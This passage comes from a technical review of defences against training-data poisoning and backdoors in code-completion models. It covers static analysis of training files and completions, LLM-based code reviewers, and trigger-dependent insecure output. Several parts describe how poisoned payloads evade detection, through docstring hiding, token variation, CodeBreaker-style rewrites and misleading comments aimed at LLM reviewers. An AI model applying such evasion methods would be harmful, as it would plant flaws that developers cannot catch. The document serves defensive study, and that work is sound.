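The numerator is the share of all files that are poisoned and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are clean and flagged. "Clean" here means only that no attacker planted the file, so flagging an honest programmer's real vulnerability counts as a false positive.

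This is why a scanner can correctly flag insecure code and still be useless for finding poison. Improta and colleagues checked 400 of their Semgrep warnings by hand and judged 97.75% of them correct. But nobody is known to have poisoned The Stack, so quite possibly none of those warnings pointed to an attacker.

In the main experiment by Aghakhani's team, 160 of 80,000 files were poison, so p is 0.2%. Suppose the payload is visible in every poison file, the defender knows it and the rule finds all of them, which makes r equal to 1. If each of the 504 `send_file` calls was in a different file, the false positive rate is 504/614,901, or 0.082%. Among the 79,840 clean files, the rule would flag about 65. The precision is then

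160 / (160 + 65) = 71%.

The table repeats the calculation for other searches. The last column shows the results for the same 160 poison files in a dataset of 10 million files.

| What the defender searches for | Clean files flagged, out of 79,840 | Precision, 80,000 files | Precision, 10 million files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct Jinja2 call | 1 | 99% | 58% |
| `yaml.load` with `yaml.Loader` | 11 | 93% | 10% |
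| `send_file` | 65 | 71% | 2% |
| Any unsafe deserialization | 190 | 46% | 0.7% |
| Any problem, if the scanner flags 5% of clean files (assumption) | 3,992 | 3.9% | 0.03% |

The deserialization row is for a defender who knows the type of weakness but not the exact call. Its false positive rate comes from the Semgrep results of Improta and colleagues, in which about 0.24% of functions had this weakness. Most files contain several functions, so the real precision would probably be lower.

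The 5% in the last row is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a scanner that reports only security problems. If 1% of functions have such a problem, each file contains five functions and the problems are scattered at random, the scanner will flag about 5% of files. Bandit flags 6% of functions, so the same calculation gives 27% of files and a precision of 0.7%.

The last row also assumes perfect recall. If the scanner found only half the poison, precision would fall from 3.9% to 2%. Even a scanner with perfect recall would have to flag no more than 0.2% of unpoisoned files for half of its flagged files to be poison. Better rules for spotting vulnerabilities would not get the rate that low, because the scanner would still flag honest mistakes in the training data, which are real vulnerabilities too.

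The column for 10 million files matters if the attack's success depends more on the number of poison files than on their share of the dataset, as the experiments described earlier suggest. In that case, the attacker's files stay few while the number of honest mistakes grows with the dataset. If the attacker instead has to plant more files in proportion to the dataset, the poisoned share stays at 0.2% and the precision stays the same as in the column for 80,000 files.

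A defender who knows the payload can also compare the total number of `send_file` calls with the number expected. In 80,000 files, the expected number is about 65, and the count would usually fall within 16 of that by chance. A count of 225 would clearly show that something had changed, though not which 160 files were responsible. In 10 million files, the defender would expect about 8,200 calls, give or take 180, so an extra 160 would go unnoticed. The expected rate also has to come from similar code known to be clean. Web projects contain far more `send_file` calls than scientific ones, so a change in the mix of projects could look like an attack.

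The defender needs evidence from outside the code to identify individual planted files. If most of the extra calls come from a few new accounts that published similar projects in the same month, poisoning becomes a much better explanation than coincidence. But this is not proof, because a popular tutorial or a programming course can produce the same pattern.

### The cost of deleting everything flagged

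At a precision of 3.9%, a developer who deletes every flagged file would remove about 25 clean files for every poisoned one. This may still be the right choice, because it removes about 5% of the training data. Reading all 4,152 flagged files would take 69 hours at one minute each, and might not settle which ones are poisoned.

The best evidence on what a model loses when flagged code is removed from its training data comes from Improta and colleagues. They fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on all 4.4 million functions, and a second copy on the same set without the 5.8% that Semgrep had flagged or could not parse. Each model then wrote the same 551,641 functions.

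| Measure | Full data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with at least one Semgrep warning | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| All warnings | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security warnings (calculated from their share) | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| HumanEval problems solved on the first try | 51% | 50% |

The one-point difference on HumanEval was not statistically significant, so deleting the flagged code did no visible harm. Warnings in the model's output fell by 69% overall, but security warnings fell by only 45%. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that DeepSeek-Coder had already been pre-trained on two trillion tokens, which the team could not clean. The team also used the same Semgrep rules to clean the data and to grade the results, so a flaw that no rule covers would have stayed in the training data and gone uncounted in the output.

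Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review, found ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to insecure output, and one study in which a model improved after filtering even though it had 10% fewer examples. Xia and Alalfi compared a model trained on functions that had passed Bandit with one trained on the unfiltered set. On a database task, the model trained on filtered data used placeholders, while the other pasted the user name into the query. But Xia and Alalfi call their own evidence weak. They tested only five prompts, both models' code for the database task needed repairs, and most of the other output was too broken to judge.

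None of these results shows whether filtering the training data makes a model worse at using security-relevant interfaces. HumanEval can't measure this because its short puzzles rarely involve encryption, databases or web servers. For example, a Flask developer needs `send_file` to send a report that a program has just created in memory, because `send_from_directory` can't do that. A model trained without examples of `send_file` would be less helpful with this task and might produce a worse solution.

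The loss did not occur in one example from Improta and colleagues, where the models were asked to hash a vehicle's listing number. The model trained on all the data used MD5, while the model trained on cleaned data kept the same interface but used SHA-256. The example also shows that the filter is imprecise, since nothing in the request suggests that the hash had a security purpose.

Developers can lose less code by deleting only the flagged function instead of the whole file. They could also keep the file but exclude the flagged tokens from the training loss, so that the insecure call remains as context but the model isn't trained to predict it. Neither of the two filtering experiments tried this. Keeping a copy of whatever they remove, with a record of its source, would help them investigate later whether there was an attack.

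Deletion removes only the poison that the scanner can detect. The docstring attacks would pass through such a filter, and the developer might wrongly conclude from the shorter list of warnings that the data was safe.

### When a model writes worse code in some contexts

A backdoored code model writes insecure code in some contexts and normal code in others, but unpoisoned models do too. This pattern alone therefore doesn't show that a finished model was poisoned.

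In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 50 coding tasks. It added a short phrase about the client to the instructions, such as "based in Taiwan". It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, producing 30,250 responses. Without any added phrase, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. The share rose to 27.2% when the client was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

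CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of up to 50%, which is relative to the baseline. The Tibet result is an increase of 8.2 percentage points. In that test, 68 of 250 responses were vulnerable, so the margin of error is at least 5.5 points. If 120 phrases had no effect, about six would still differ significantly from the baseline at the usual 5% level. CrowdStrike reports that several differences were significant but doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

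Chance is still a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because the phrases that stood out are about topics the Chinese government treats as sensitive. A smaller model trained on R1's responses behaved similarly.

Another weakness is that a language model judged the responses, and it agreed with a human on only 91% of a sample of 85. If its errors were equally common with and without the phrases, they would make a real difference look smaller. The errors could create a false difference only if the phrases influenced the judge, for example because the generated code named the client. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it guarded against this.

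The effect is probably real, but it is not evidence that somebody planted the behavior. CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the government's political line, and that the model learned negative associations with these groups, which affected its code. This explanation is also unproven, but if it is right, the insecure code is an accidental result of training.

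The kinds of mistakes look more like an accident than like the attacks described so far, which teach a model one particular flaw in code that otherwise works. In CrowdStrike's example, the response for a financial institution in Tibet contained hard-coded secrets, unsafe handling of user data, and invalid PHP. An attacker who wants a developer to accept the suggestion would not want the code to be invalid. In another test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group and left its administration page open to anyone. A request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

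The surrounding code can have a much larger effect. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a memory error, then asked coding agents to write it again. Each task had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 91% of solutions compiled and withstood the known exploit when the similar code was secure, compared with 42% when it was insecure. All five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse when the similar code was insecure, by 35.4 percentage points on average.

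The team chose places with similar code nearby, so the effect is probably smaller in everyday work. When agents in their other experiment wrote a new web application next to unrelated ones, the effect was smaller, with an average gap of 7.8 points between secure and insecure neighbors. Telling the agents to follow the existing style increased the effect, and warning them not to copy bugs did not remove it in the C and C++ projects.

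Suppose a company suspects a targeted attack because its assistant writes insecure code only in the company's own repository. A backdoor triggered by the company's copyright line could cause this, but an unpoisoned model would do the same if the repository were full of old vulnerabilities. The company can distinguish the two by changing one thing at a time. If it fixes the surrounding code but keeps the copyright line, and the insecure suggestions stop, the old code was the likely cause. If they continue until the company removes the copyright line, a planted trigger becomes more plausible.

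The assistant's memory is another possible cause of insecure code. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) found that assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can store a user's insecure habits and apply them in later sessions without telling the user. An auditor who repeats a developer's prompt from a fresh account might get secure code and mistake the difference for a trigger aimed at that developer. Clearing the memory before the test rules out this explanation.

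## Static analysis of training code and of suggestions

A defender can run static analysis on the training files before training, and on each completion before a developer accepts it. The first scan is meant to keep poison out of the model, but most of the files it flags will contain honest mistakes. The second scan only has to detect dangerous code. Its warnings about honest mistakes are useful, because the developer doesn't want those mistakes either.

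### Three kinds of rule

The simplest rules match a name and ignore the context. For example, a rule might flag every call to `pickle.loads`, a Python function that can run an attacker's commands while it loads data. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Command Injection Vulnerability Analysis in Python* (2025), Bandit flagged 186 of 190 functions that might have allowed command injection. It missed only two vulnerabilities that GPT-4 found, but a developer would still have to read nearly every function.

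Other rules check whether an argument has a specific constant value. For example, a rule can flag `requests.get(url, verify=False)` but ignore `requests.get(url)`. If the programmer stores `False` in a variable first, the scanner also has to track that variable's value, which Semgrep can do.

The most complex rules follow untrusted data to a dangerous call, which is known as taint analysis. Here is an SQL injection in Flask:

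```python
user_id = request.args.get("id")
query = f"SELECT name FROM users WHERE id = {user_id}"
db.execute(query)
```

The analyzer marks `user_id` as tainted because it comes from a web request. The second line puts `user_id` into `query`, so `query` becomes tainted too. The third line passes `query` to a database call on the rule's list of dangerous functions, so the analyzer raises a warning. If the program had converted the ID to an integer first, a good rule would remove the mark.

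| Tool | Matches names and constant arguments | Follows untrusted data |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Yes, in Python only | No |
| Semgrep, free edition | Yes | Within one file at most |
| CodeQL | Yes | Across functions and files |
| Snyk Code | Yes | Yes, but its maker does not publish the rules |
| SonarCloud | Yes | Yes |

Gu, Yan and Yao (2026) note in *PyFlow* that most of Semgrep's available security rules match patterns, although the tool supports taint analysis. CodeQL turns the program into a database, and each rule is a query on it. SonarCloud is the hosted version of SonarQube.

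### Scanning files before training

Training sets contain millions of files in many languages, often without the rest of the project. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) uses Semgrep on a large mixed dataset because Semgrep reads source files without compiling them. Analyzers that need a working build will fail on much old code. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) cites a study in which only 38% of the change history of 100 Java projects could still be compiled.

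Following data through whole programs also takes time. PyFlow, the taint analyzer that Gu and colleagues built, finished 159 of 206 real Python programs in an average of 20.8 seconds each, and 45 others hit the ten-minute limit. Counting the timeouts, the average was about 147 seconds per program. At that speed, 10 million repositories would take one computer 47 years, or 1,000 computers 17 days. Most repositories are probably smaller than the popular projects in this test, but a developer would still need a good reason to use that much computing time.

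Name matching takes much less computation, and it was enough for SIMPLE, where a Semgrep rule found every poison file. The rule worked because someone had already written it for the direct call to Jinja2. It misses COVERT because Semgrep and similar tools parse the file into a tree of calls, assignments and other parts, then look for a matching call in the tree rather than in the raw text. A docstring is a single string in that tree, so code inside it contributes no calls. Python's parser discards ordinary comments.

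The table shows what each check can do if the defender has a rule for the payload.

| Check | SIMPLE | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applied to live code in training files | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rule applied to live code and to code inside docstrings | Finds it | Can find it | Misses it |
| Removing comments and docstrings | No effect | Removes the payload | Removes the payload |
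| Removing near-duplicate files | Removes only the copies | Removes only the copies | Removes only the copies |
| Rule applied to completions | Can find it | Can find it | Can find it |

### Docstrings, comments and duplicates

A text search of the whole file is the simplest way to find a COVERT payload. Searching for the Jinja2 call would raise few false alarms because the call is rare in public code. Searches for other insecure functions would raise more, because documentation often names these functions to warn against them.

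A defender who doesn't know the payload could extract each docstring, try to parse it as Python, and run all the usual rules on whatever parses. This should catch COVERT, which puts a whole program in the docstring, although Aghakhani and colleagues did not try it. The scan would also flag usage examples in documentation and old code that honest programmers had disabled. It would miss TrojanPuzzle in the template case.

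Stripping all comments and docstrings removes both payloads without any detection rule, but it also removes text the model learns from. Aghakhani and colleagues did not measure this loss, though they cite industry and academic work on the importance of comments for code suggestion. Programmers often write a comment describing a function and expect the assistant to write the code, and HumanEval presents its problems the same way. A developer considering this defense could estimate the loss by training two small models, one on code with comments and one on code without them, and comparing their scores.

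A less drastic option than stripping docstrings is to keep them as context but exclude their tokens from the training loss. The model could still learn how a description relates to the code below it, but it would not be trained to predict the payload inside a COVERT docstring. It would also become worse at writing documentation. This option has not been tested against these attacks, and neither option covers other text that never runs, such as README files.

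Removing near-duplicates costs little, because a model gains little from reading the same file twice. A common method splits each file into short overlapping runs of tokens and compares the two sets of runs, A and B:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose two versions of a TrojanPuzzle file each have 500 runs of five tokens and differ only in one random token, which appears in two places. Each place affects five runs, so the files share 490 runs and each has 10 of its own. Their similarity is 490/510, or 96%, so a filter that drops files more than 85% similar to another would keep only one version. In the main experiment, such a filter could reduce the 160 poison files to the ten originals. The experiments don't show whether ten files would be enough for an attack.

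This filter is most useful against TrojanPuzzle, which needs copies, unlike SIMPLE and COVERT. If an attacker adds random comments to make the files less alike, a defender could ignore comment lines when comparing them, but the attacker could then vary something else.

### Scanning completions

A successful COVERT attack has to make the model suggest the insecure call as live code, because the developer needs code that works. A successful TrojanPuzzle attack also has to restore the missing word. The Semgrep rule missed both kinds of training file because the payload was in a docstring, but it can match the call when the model suggests it.

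Aghakhani and colleagues left this defense out of their evaluation because an attacker can plant code that isn't insecure. For example, a cloud company could poison a model to recommend its own libraries over a rival's. That is a good reason to want other defenses as well, but output scanning is still just as useful against insecure code.

A completion is often too short to scan alone. It may start in the middle of a line and use variables the programmer defined earlier. The scanner should therefore insert the completion into the open file and parse the result. It should also compare the warnings with those from before the insertion, so the developer doesn't see old warnings with every suggestion.

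In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested an even earlier check, running Semgrep each time the model finished a line if the code so far was valid Python. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, a fast model (1.2 to 3.0 seconds per program), one version of this method took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long as normal generation, including the time spent rewriting flagged code. This delay may be acceptable when an agent writes a whole program, but not when an editor suggests code as someone types. Scanning once, at the end of the completion, avoids most of the delay.

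CodeBreaker (Yan et al., 2024) found ways to rewrite payloads, without changing what they do, so that they passed leading static analyzers both in training code and in suggestions. The analyzers included Semgrep, CodeQL, Snyk Code, Bandit and SonarCloud.

### What static analysis misses

Static analyzers can miss flaws that their rules don't cover. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) scanned 1,355 Python samples from three collections of vulnerable or risky code with Bandit and Semgrep, which found nothing in 654 of them. GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, then looked for possible flaws in those 654 samples and tried to exploit them in an isolated container. It fully or partly confirmed an exploitable flaw in 95 (14.5%). Because the same model proposed and tested the flaws, it could have missed some and wrongly confirmed others. The rate in ordinary code would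 probably be lower, because these collections were chosen for their security problems.

Both scanners missed some of the flaws that the model confirmed most often, including weak random numbers (CWE-338) and password hashing with too little computation (CWE-916). CWE-916 is essentially the mistake that Schuster and colleagues planted when they lowered the iteration count. To detect it, a defender can add a rule that flags any constant iteration count below a chosen minimum.

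Updating a scanner can also make it miss vulnerabilities it used to detect. Tang and colleagues cite a test of 114 CodeQL versions on 3,993 known vulnerabilities, in which CodeQL stopped detecting 21 of them after a version change. A defender can check for this by keeping a few files with known payloads and rescanning them after every update.

**Code that the tool cannot parse.** A scanner that fails to parse a file may report no warnings, which looks the same as a clean result. In Tang and colleagues' tests on C and C++ code, 79% of the Semgrep scans produced messages about parsing problems or timeouts, yet every scan reported success. A filter for training data should check for these messages and treat the affected files as unscanned. The same applies to completions that stop mid-expression.

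**Data flow across files.** Suppose the model suggests `return send_file(path)` in a helper function, and another file passes a visitor's input to that function. A scanner limited to the open file can only flag every such call or none. A scan of the whole project can follow the input, but this is difficult in Python. Gu and colleagues explain that a variable can hold unrelated types of object, so the analyzer often can't tell which function a call will run.

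Following data further can also cause false alarms. *ZeroFalse* (2025) attributes them to paths that the program can never take, safety checks that the tool doesn't recognize, and incomplete information about library functions.

**Design flaws.** Lunghi and colleagues list missing authorization checks among the flaws that pattern-based rules cannot detect. For example, a web page might let any logged-in user delete any account, even though every function call in its code is safe. To detect this, a scanner would need a description of what the program is supposed to allow, which the code rarely contains.

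### Accuracy on real vulnerabilities

Few researchers measure how accurate these tools are. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analyzers for security, found only 43 papers that reported precision and 39 that reported recall.

The most relevant test for Python uses 108 known vulnerabilities from 62 open-source projects. *An Empirical Study on Static Application Security Testing SAST Tools for Python* (2026) introduced it to compare eight tools chosen from 117, and Gu and colleagues reused it with PyFlow added. A tool got credit only if it reported the right type of flaw in the right function. To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the tools on 98 fixed versions of the same programs. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

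| Tool | Recall, synthetic programs | Recall, real vulnerabilities | Precision, real vulnerabilities | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 40.0% | 27.8% | 60.0% | about 20% |
| Semgrep | 65.8% | 40.7% | 65.7% | about 23% |
| CodeQL | 40.8% | 31.8% | 72.3% | about 13% |
| Snyk | 70.5% | 11.9% | 80.0% | about 3% |
| PyFlow | 85.8% | 48.1% | 71.2% | about 21% |

Snyk found 70.5% of the flaws in short synthetic programs written by a language model but only 11.9% of those in real projects, which shows why synthetic tests are a poor guide to performance on real code. PyFlow had the highest recall on real code, but its developers ran the comparison and used the other tools with default settings. They also claim that PyFlow had the best precision on the synthetic programs, but four other tools scored higher in their own table.

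The precision figures look reassuring because about half the programs in the test are vulnerable, a far higher share than in a training set.

Other studies also report low recall. *QLCoder* (2025) reports that CodeQL found 20.0% of 130 known vulnerabilities. In *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025), CodeQL's average recall was 28.4%, compared with 18.7% for SonarQube.

Tang and colleagues tested whether analyzers could distinguish vulnerable C and C++ code from the fixed code in the same projects. They used about 20,000 cases and counted a case as flagged if the tool reported anything relevant in the files the fix changed. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones. The 2026 version of CodeQL flagged 20.7% and 21.3%, respectively. One general rule produced 63% of Semgrep's findings.

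This test is harsh, because a fixed file can contain other real flaws, and a fix may change only a few lines in a file with many warnings. It still shows that a warning somewhere in a file is weak evidence that the tool found the flaw in question. Newer versions of CodeQL scored higher on F1 mainly because they flagged more files, both vulnerable and fixed. The test doesn't show that a rule for one payload would fail, since such a rule looks for exactly the code that differs between the secure and insecure versions.

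A general scan can produce too many false alarms to be practical. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) ran CodeQL on 167 versions of Java projects with known vulnerabilities. The ten noisiest queries produced 19,456 false alarms, about 117 per version. The study counted every alert unrelated to the known vulnerability as false, so some may point to other real flaws. Checking an alert takes about ten minutes, according to a report by the security company Ghost Security, described in Help Net Security's *91% noise*. At that rate, checking the false alarms for one version would take more than 19 hours. The company also says that over 91% of the vulnerabilities it flagged in nearly 3,000 repositories were false alarms, but its report promotes using AI to sort alerts, so that figure needs independent confirmation.

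### Accuracy on model-written code

The best recent evidence on scanning completions comes from Lunghi and colleagues, who compared warnings from Semgrep and Bandit with the results of separate security tests. They used three benchmarks: BaxBench, which runs exploits against web backends; SecEvalPlus, which has a security test for each task; and RiskyPy, which contains only tasks for which a scanner had flagged an earlier model's solution. The table covers the working programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The last column is calculated from the paper's results.

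| Benchmark | Working programs | Insecure | Insecure programs flagged (recall) | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 166 | 41.0% | 32.4% | about 36% |
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 62.0% | 4.2% | about 2% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 45.5% | 93.8% | about 86% |

On BaxBench, the scanners flagged secure programs slightly more often than insecure ones. The most common warning was about servers that listen on `0.0.0.0`, which the task required so that the tests could reach the server from outside its container. On SecEvalPlus, the scanners missed nearly all the flaws because few had a recognizable pattern. On RiskyPy, they caught most of the insecure programs but also flagged a large share of the secure ones, so a warning was weak evidence that a program was insecure.

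The RiskyPy figures are the least certain because a language model classified the programs as secure or insecure, and two experts who labeled 50 of them agreed with each other on only 33. Results for two older Qwen models varied, but warnings were never much more common among insecure programs than among working programs in general.

Running a second, similar scanner may add little. In *SecDrift* (2026), Bandit flagged 515 samples of model-written code, and Semgrep flagged 363 of those and no others. Both tools rely heavily on matching names and constant arguments. A taint analyzer or an exploit test would be a more useful second check.

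These studies tested general rule sets on many kinds of flaw. A defender worried about a few payloads should instead test the rules that detect those payloads, using secure and insecure examples from the company's own code.

### What to do with a warning

The assistant can show the warning, withhold the suggestion, or have the model try again. Lunghi and colleagues tested the last option in a method they call Steering. When Semgrep raises a warning, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue. If the same warning comes back, the model starts over.

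On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the model to criticize and revise its own code, without any scanner, raised the share almost as much, to 63.5%, but used far more tokens. Neither Qwen model improved significantly with Steering.

On BaxBench, Steering reduced the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked from 65.9% to 48.0%, mostly because the model followed the warning about `0.0.0.0` and made the server unreachable. The models removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt instructed them to put the task first. A company should therefore turn off rules that conflict with how it runs its software before using a scanner to direct the model.

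*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) also raises the risk that a model will remove the warning without removing the flaw. On RiskyPy, analyzer-guided methods significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but the separate security judge found a significant improvement in only two. A team that judges success by its scanner's warning count will overestimate how much safer the code has become.

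None of these models was deliberately poisoned. When a poisoned model tries again, the trigger may still be in the prompt, and the model might write the same flaw in a form that the rule doesn't match. For payloads with a simple secure replacement, the editor can avoid this risk by making the change itself. For example, it could remove `verify=False` from a suggestion and tell the developer, who could put it back for a local test.

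## Language models and developers as reviewers of suggested code

The payloads in the CodeBreaker attack evaded all five static analyzers they were tested against. A defender can add a language model, which doesn't depend on fixed patterns, to review each suggestion and report any vulnerability it finds. After that, the only remaining check is the developer who decides whether to accept the suggestion.

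### What a language model adds to fixed rules

A language-model reviewer's prompt contains the code and an instruction to look for vulnerabilities, and the model writes its verdict as text. It can use clues that a rule doesn't check. For example, the variable names suggest that MD5 is dangerous in `hashlib.md5(password)` but harmless in `hashlib.md5(thumbnail)`.

A capable model can also work out what roundabout code does. For example, it may detect that a program turns off certificate checks even if the program computes the setting in several steps, whereas a rule for `verify=False` covers only the forms its author anticipated. A model can detect a missing authorization check too, because a name like `delete_account` suggests that the function should check who is making the request.

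The drawback of this flexibility is that other text can influence the verdict. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mitropoulos and colleagues in which misleading descriptions of a code change biased the models that reviewed it. A poisoned model could likewise suggest a payload with a comment describing it as safe. Removing comments before the review prevents this, but also removes honest explanations of what the code is for.

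### Open review and named checks

A defender can ask the model to find any flaw in the code (an open review) or to check for one particular flaw, such as disabled certificate checking (a named check). An open review works even if the defender has no idea what the payload might be, but the model has to choose which of many possible concerns to report. A named check focuses the model on the relevant flaw, but only if the defender has thought of it.

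Yan and colleagues compared an open review with a named check on 300 vulnerable samples covering 15 flaws. For each flaw, they had GPT-4 write ten samples designed to get past static analysis and ten designed to get past GPT-4 itself. In the open review, a model could report up to three flaws. In the named check, they gave the model the correct flaw and asked whether the code contained it. They call these "zero-shot" and "one-shot" prompting, terms that usually refer to the number of worked examples in a prompt. The table shows the share of vulnerable samples that each model found.

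| Reviewer | Written to pass static analysis: open review | Written to pass static analysis: named check | Written to pass GPT-4: open review | Written to pass GPT-4: named check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.00% | 67.33% | 12.00% | 22.67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.67% | 100.00% | 94.67% | 98.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.33% | 99.33% | 88.67% | 100.00% |

GPT-4's scores in the last two columns are low by design, because the samples had to evade it. The newer models found nearly everything in the named check, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini did about as well as GPT-5.4.

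Most of the misses in open review involved a few flaws. GPT-5 mini missed eight of the samples written to pass static analysis, and six of those were direct calls to Jinja2. It found all ten Jinja2 calls written to pass GPT-4, perhaps because heavily disguised code looks suspicious. GPT-5.4 missed 11 of the 20 programs that accept connections on every network interface, although it found all 20 in the named check. Such a server is dangerous only if strangers can reach it, so it may be reasonable to leave it out of an open review. GPT-5.4 also missed four of the ten disabled certificate checks in the samples written to pass GPT-4, which is harder to justify.

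Every sample in this test was vulnerable, so the test measures recall but not false alarms. A program that answered "yes" to every named check would score 100%. The samples are also ten variations on each flaw, so the test is less informative than one with 300 unrelated samples.

An attacker could also test payloads against a newer reviewer. When Yan and colleagues repeated the process with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4, they obtained a sample that GPT-5.6 Sol did not report. The model identified what the code did but did not classify it as a confirmed vulnerability, and the prompt had asked only for confirmed ones. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano each reported a flaw that the team counts as the wrong one. Either model would still have stopped the payload at a company that holds back every flagged suggestion. One sample can't show how often such attacks succeed, but it shows that the high scores in the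 table may not hold against an attacker who knows which reviewer the company uses.

### How often reviewers flag harmless code

GPT-4 missed much of the disguised insecure code and also raised many false alarms. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* tested it on 40 harmless snippets, of which 20 used `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code, and 20 decoded base64, a common way of writing data as text. GPT-4 flagged all 20 `eval()` snippets and 13 of the base64 snippets. It seems to have flagged the operations regardless of how the programs used them.

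Newer models still raise many false alarms when judging isolated functions. Dahiya's team tested six general-purpose models on 150 functions in C, Java and Python, 78 of them vulnerable and 72 harmless.

| Reviewer | Vulnerable functions found (recall) | Harmless functions flagged | Median time per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15% | 13 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 28% | 8 seconds |
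| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36% | 27 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43% | 39 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 46% | 4 seconds |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 74% | 33% | 1 second |

The test included only 72 harmless functions, so the false positive rates are quite uncertain. The 95% interval is 9% to 25% for Codex and 26% to 48% for Opus 4.7. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result, since they make a security model that came first in their test, flagging 10% of the harmless functions.

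The recall scoring was strict because a model had to give the exact CWE number. A model that reported hard-coded credentials when the official answer was weak cryptography got no credit, even though a developer would still have received a warning. The false alarms may also look worse than they would in practice. Risse and colleagues found that it is often impossible to tell from a function alone whether it is vulnerable, so a cautious reviewer that can't see the rest of the program will flag some functions that are safe in context.

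A stricter test gives the reviewer both the vulnerable and the fixed version of a function, and the reviewer passes only if it flags the first and clears the second. This prevents a model from scoring well just by recognizing the kind of code that tends to have flaws. In 2024, Ding and colleagues included such pairs in their PrimeVul dataset and found that GPT-4 did little better than guessing. In tests with SecLLMHolmes, another benchmark from that year, renaming functions or variables could change a model's verdict. The models in both tests are now obsolete.

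The balanced set of 150 functions lacks this control. If Opus 4.7 had the same error rates on pairs and its verdicts on the two versions were independent, it would get 0.91 × 0.64, or 58%, of the pairs right. The real figure would probably be lower, because the versions look so alike that a reviewer will often give both the same verdict. A defender can run the paired test on the payloads that matter to the company, since the secure and insecure versions are easy to write.

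Even a fairly accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when vulnerable suggestions are rare. Suppose that 1% of suggestions are vulnerable and the reviewer flags 95% of those and 10% of the rest. Its precision is

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 9%.

Out of 10,000 suggestions, the reviewer would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 990. A developer who sees about ten false alarms for every real flaw will probably start ignoring the warnings. The company can improve the ratio by reviewing only suggestions that involve encryption, databases, web pages or other security-sensitive code. If 20% of those are vulnerable, about 70% of the same reviewer's warnings will be correct.

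Speed also limits where a model can review code. A wait of 13 to 39 seconds is too long for a suggestion that appears as someone types, but acceptable when a developer submits a finished change. The fastest option in the table, GPT-5.4 without reasoning, had the lowest recall.

### Giving the reviewer the whole project

A coding agent can look up the missing context by searching the project and reading other files. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested two general agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, alongside traditional analyzers. They first checked how many of 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects each tool found. Then they ran the tools on recent versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects and checked whether the warnings were correct. The table combines the results for all three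 languages.

| Tool | Known vulnerabilities found | Warnings on the 24 projects | Checked warnings judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 165 of 265 (62%) | 44 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 192 of 265 (72%) | 131 | 103 of 131 (79%) |
| CodeQL | 37 of 265 (14%) | 6,874 | 704 of 829 (85%) |

The last column is the share of warnings that were wrong, so it can't be compared with the share of harmless functions flagged in the previous table. The agents gave very few warnings: Codex reported fewer than two per project, although several projects have over a million lines of code. One likely reason is that the agents could trace a suspected flaw through other files and dismiss it, whereas Dahiya's models had to give a verdict on every function they received.

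Claude Code gave three times as many warnings as Codex, but only 28 were correct, compared with 35 of Codex's. Li and colleagues explain that Claude Code often reported a suspicious line before checking whether dangerous data could reach it. However, Claude Code, which reported more readily, also had higher recall on the known vulnerabilities.

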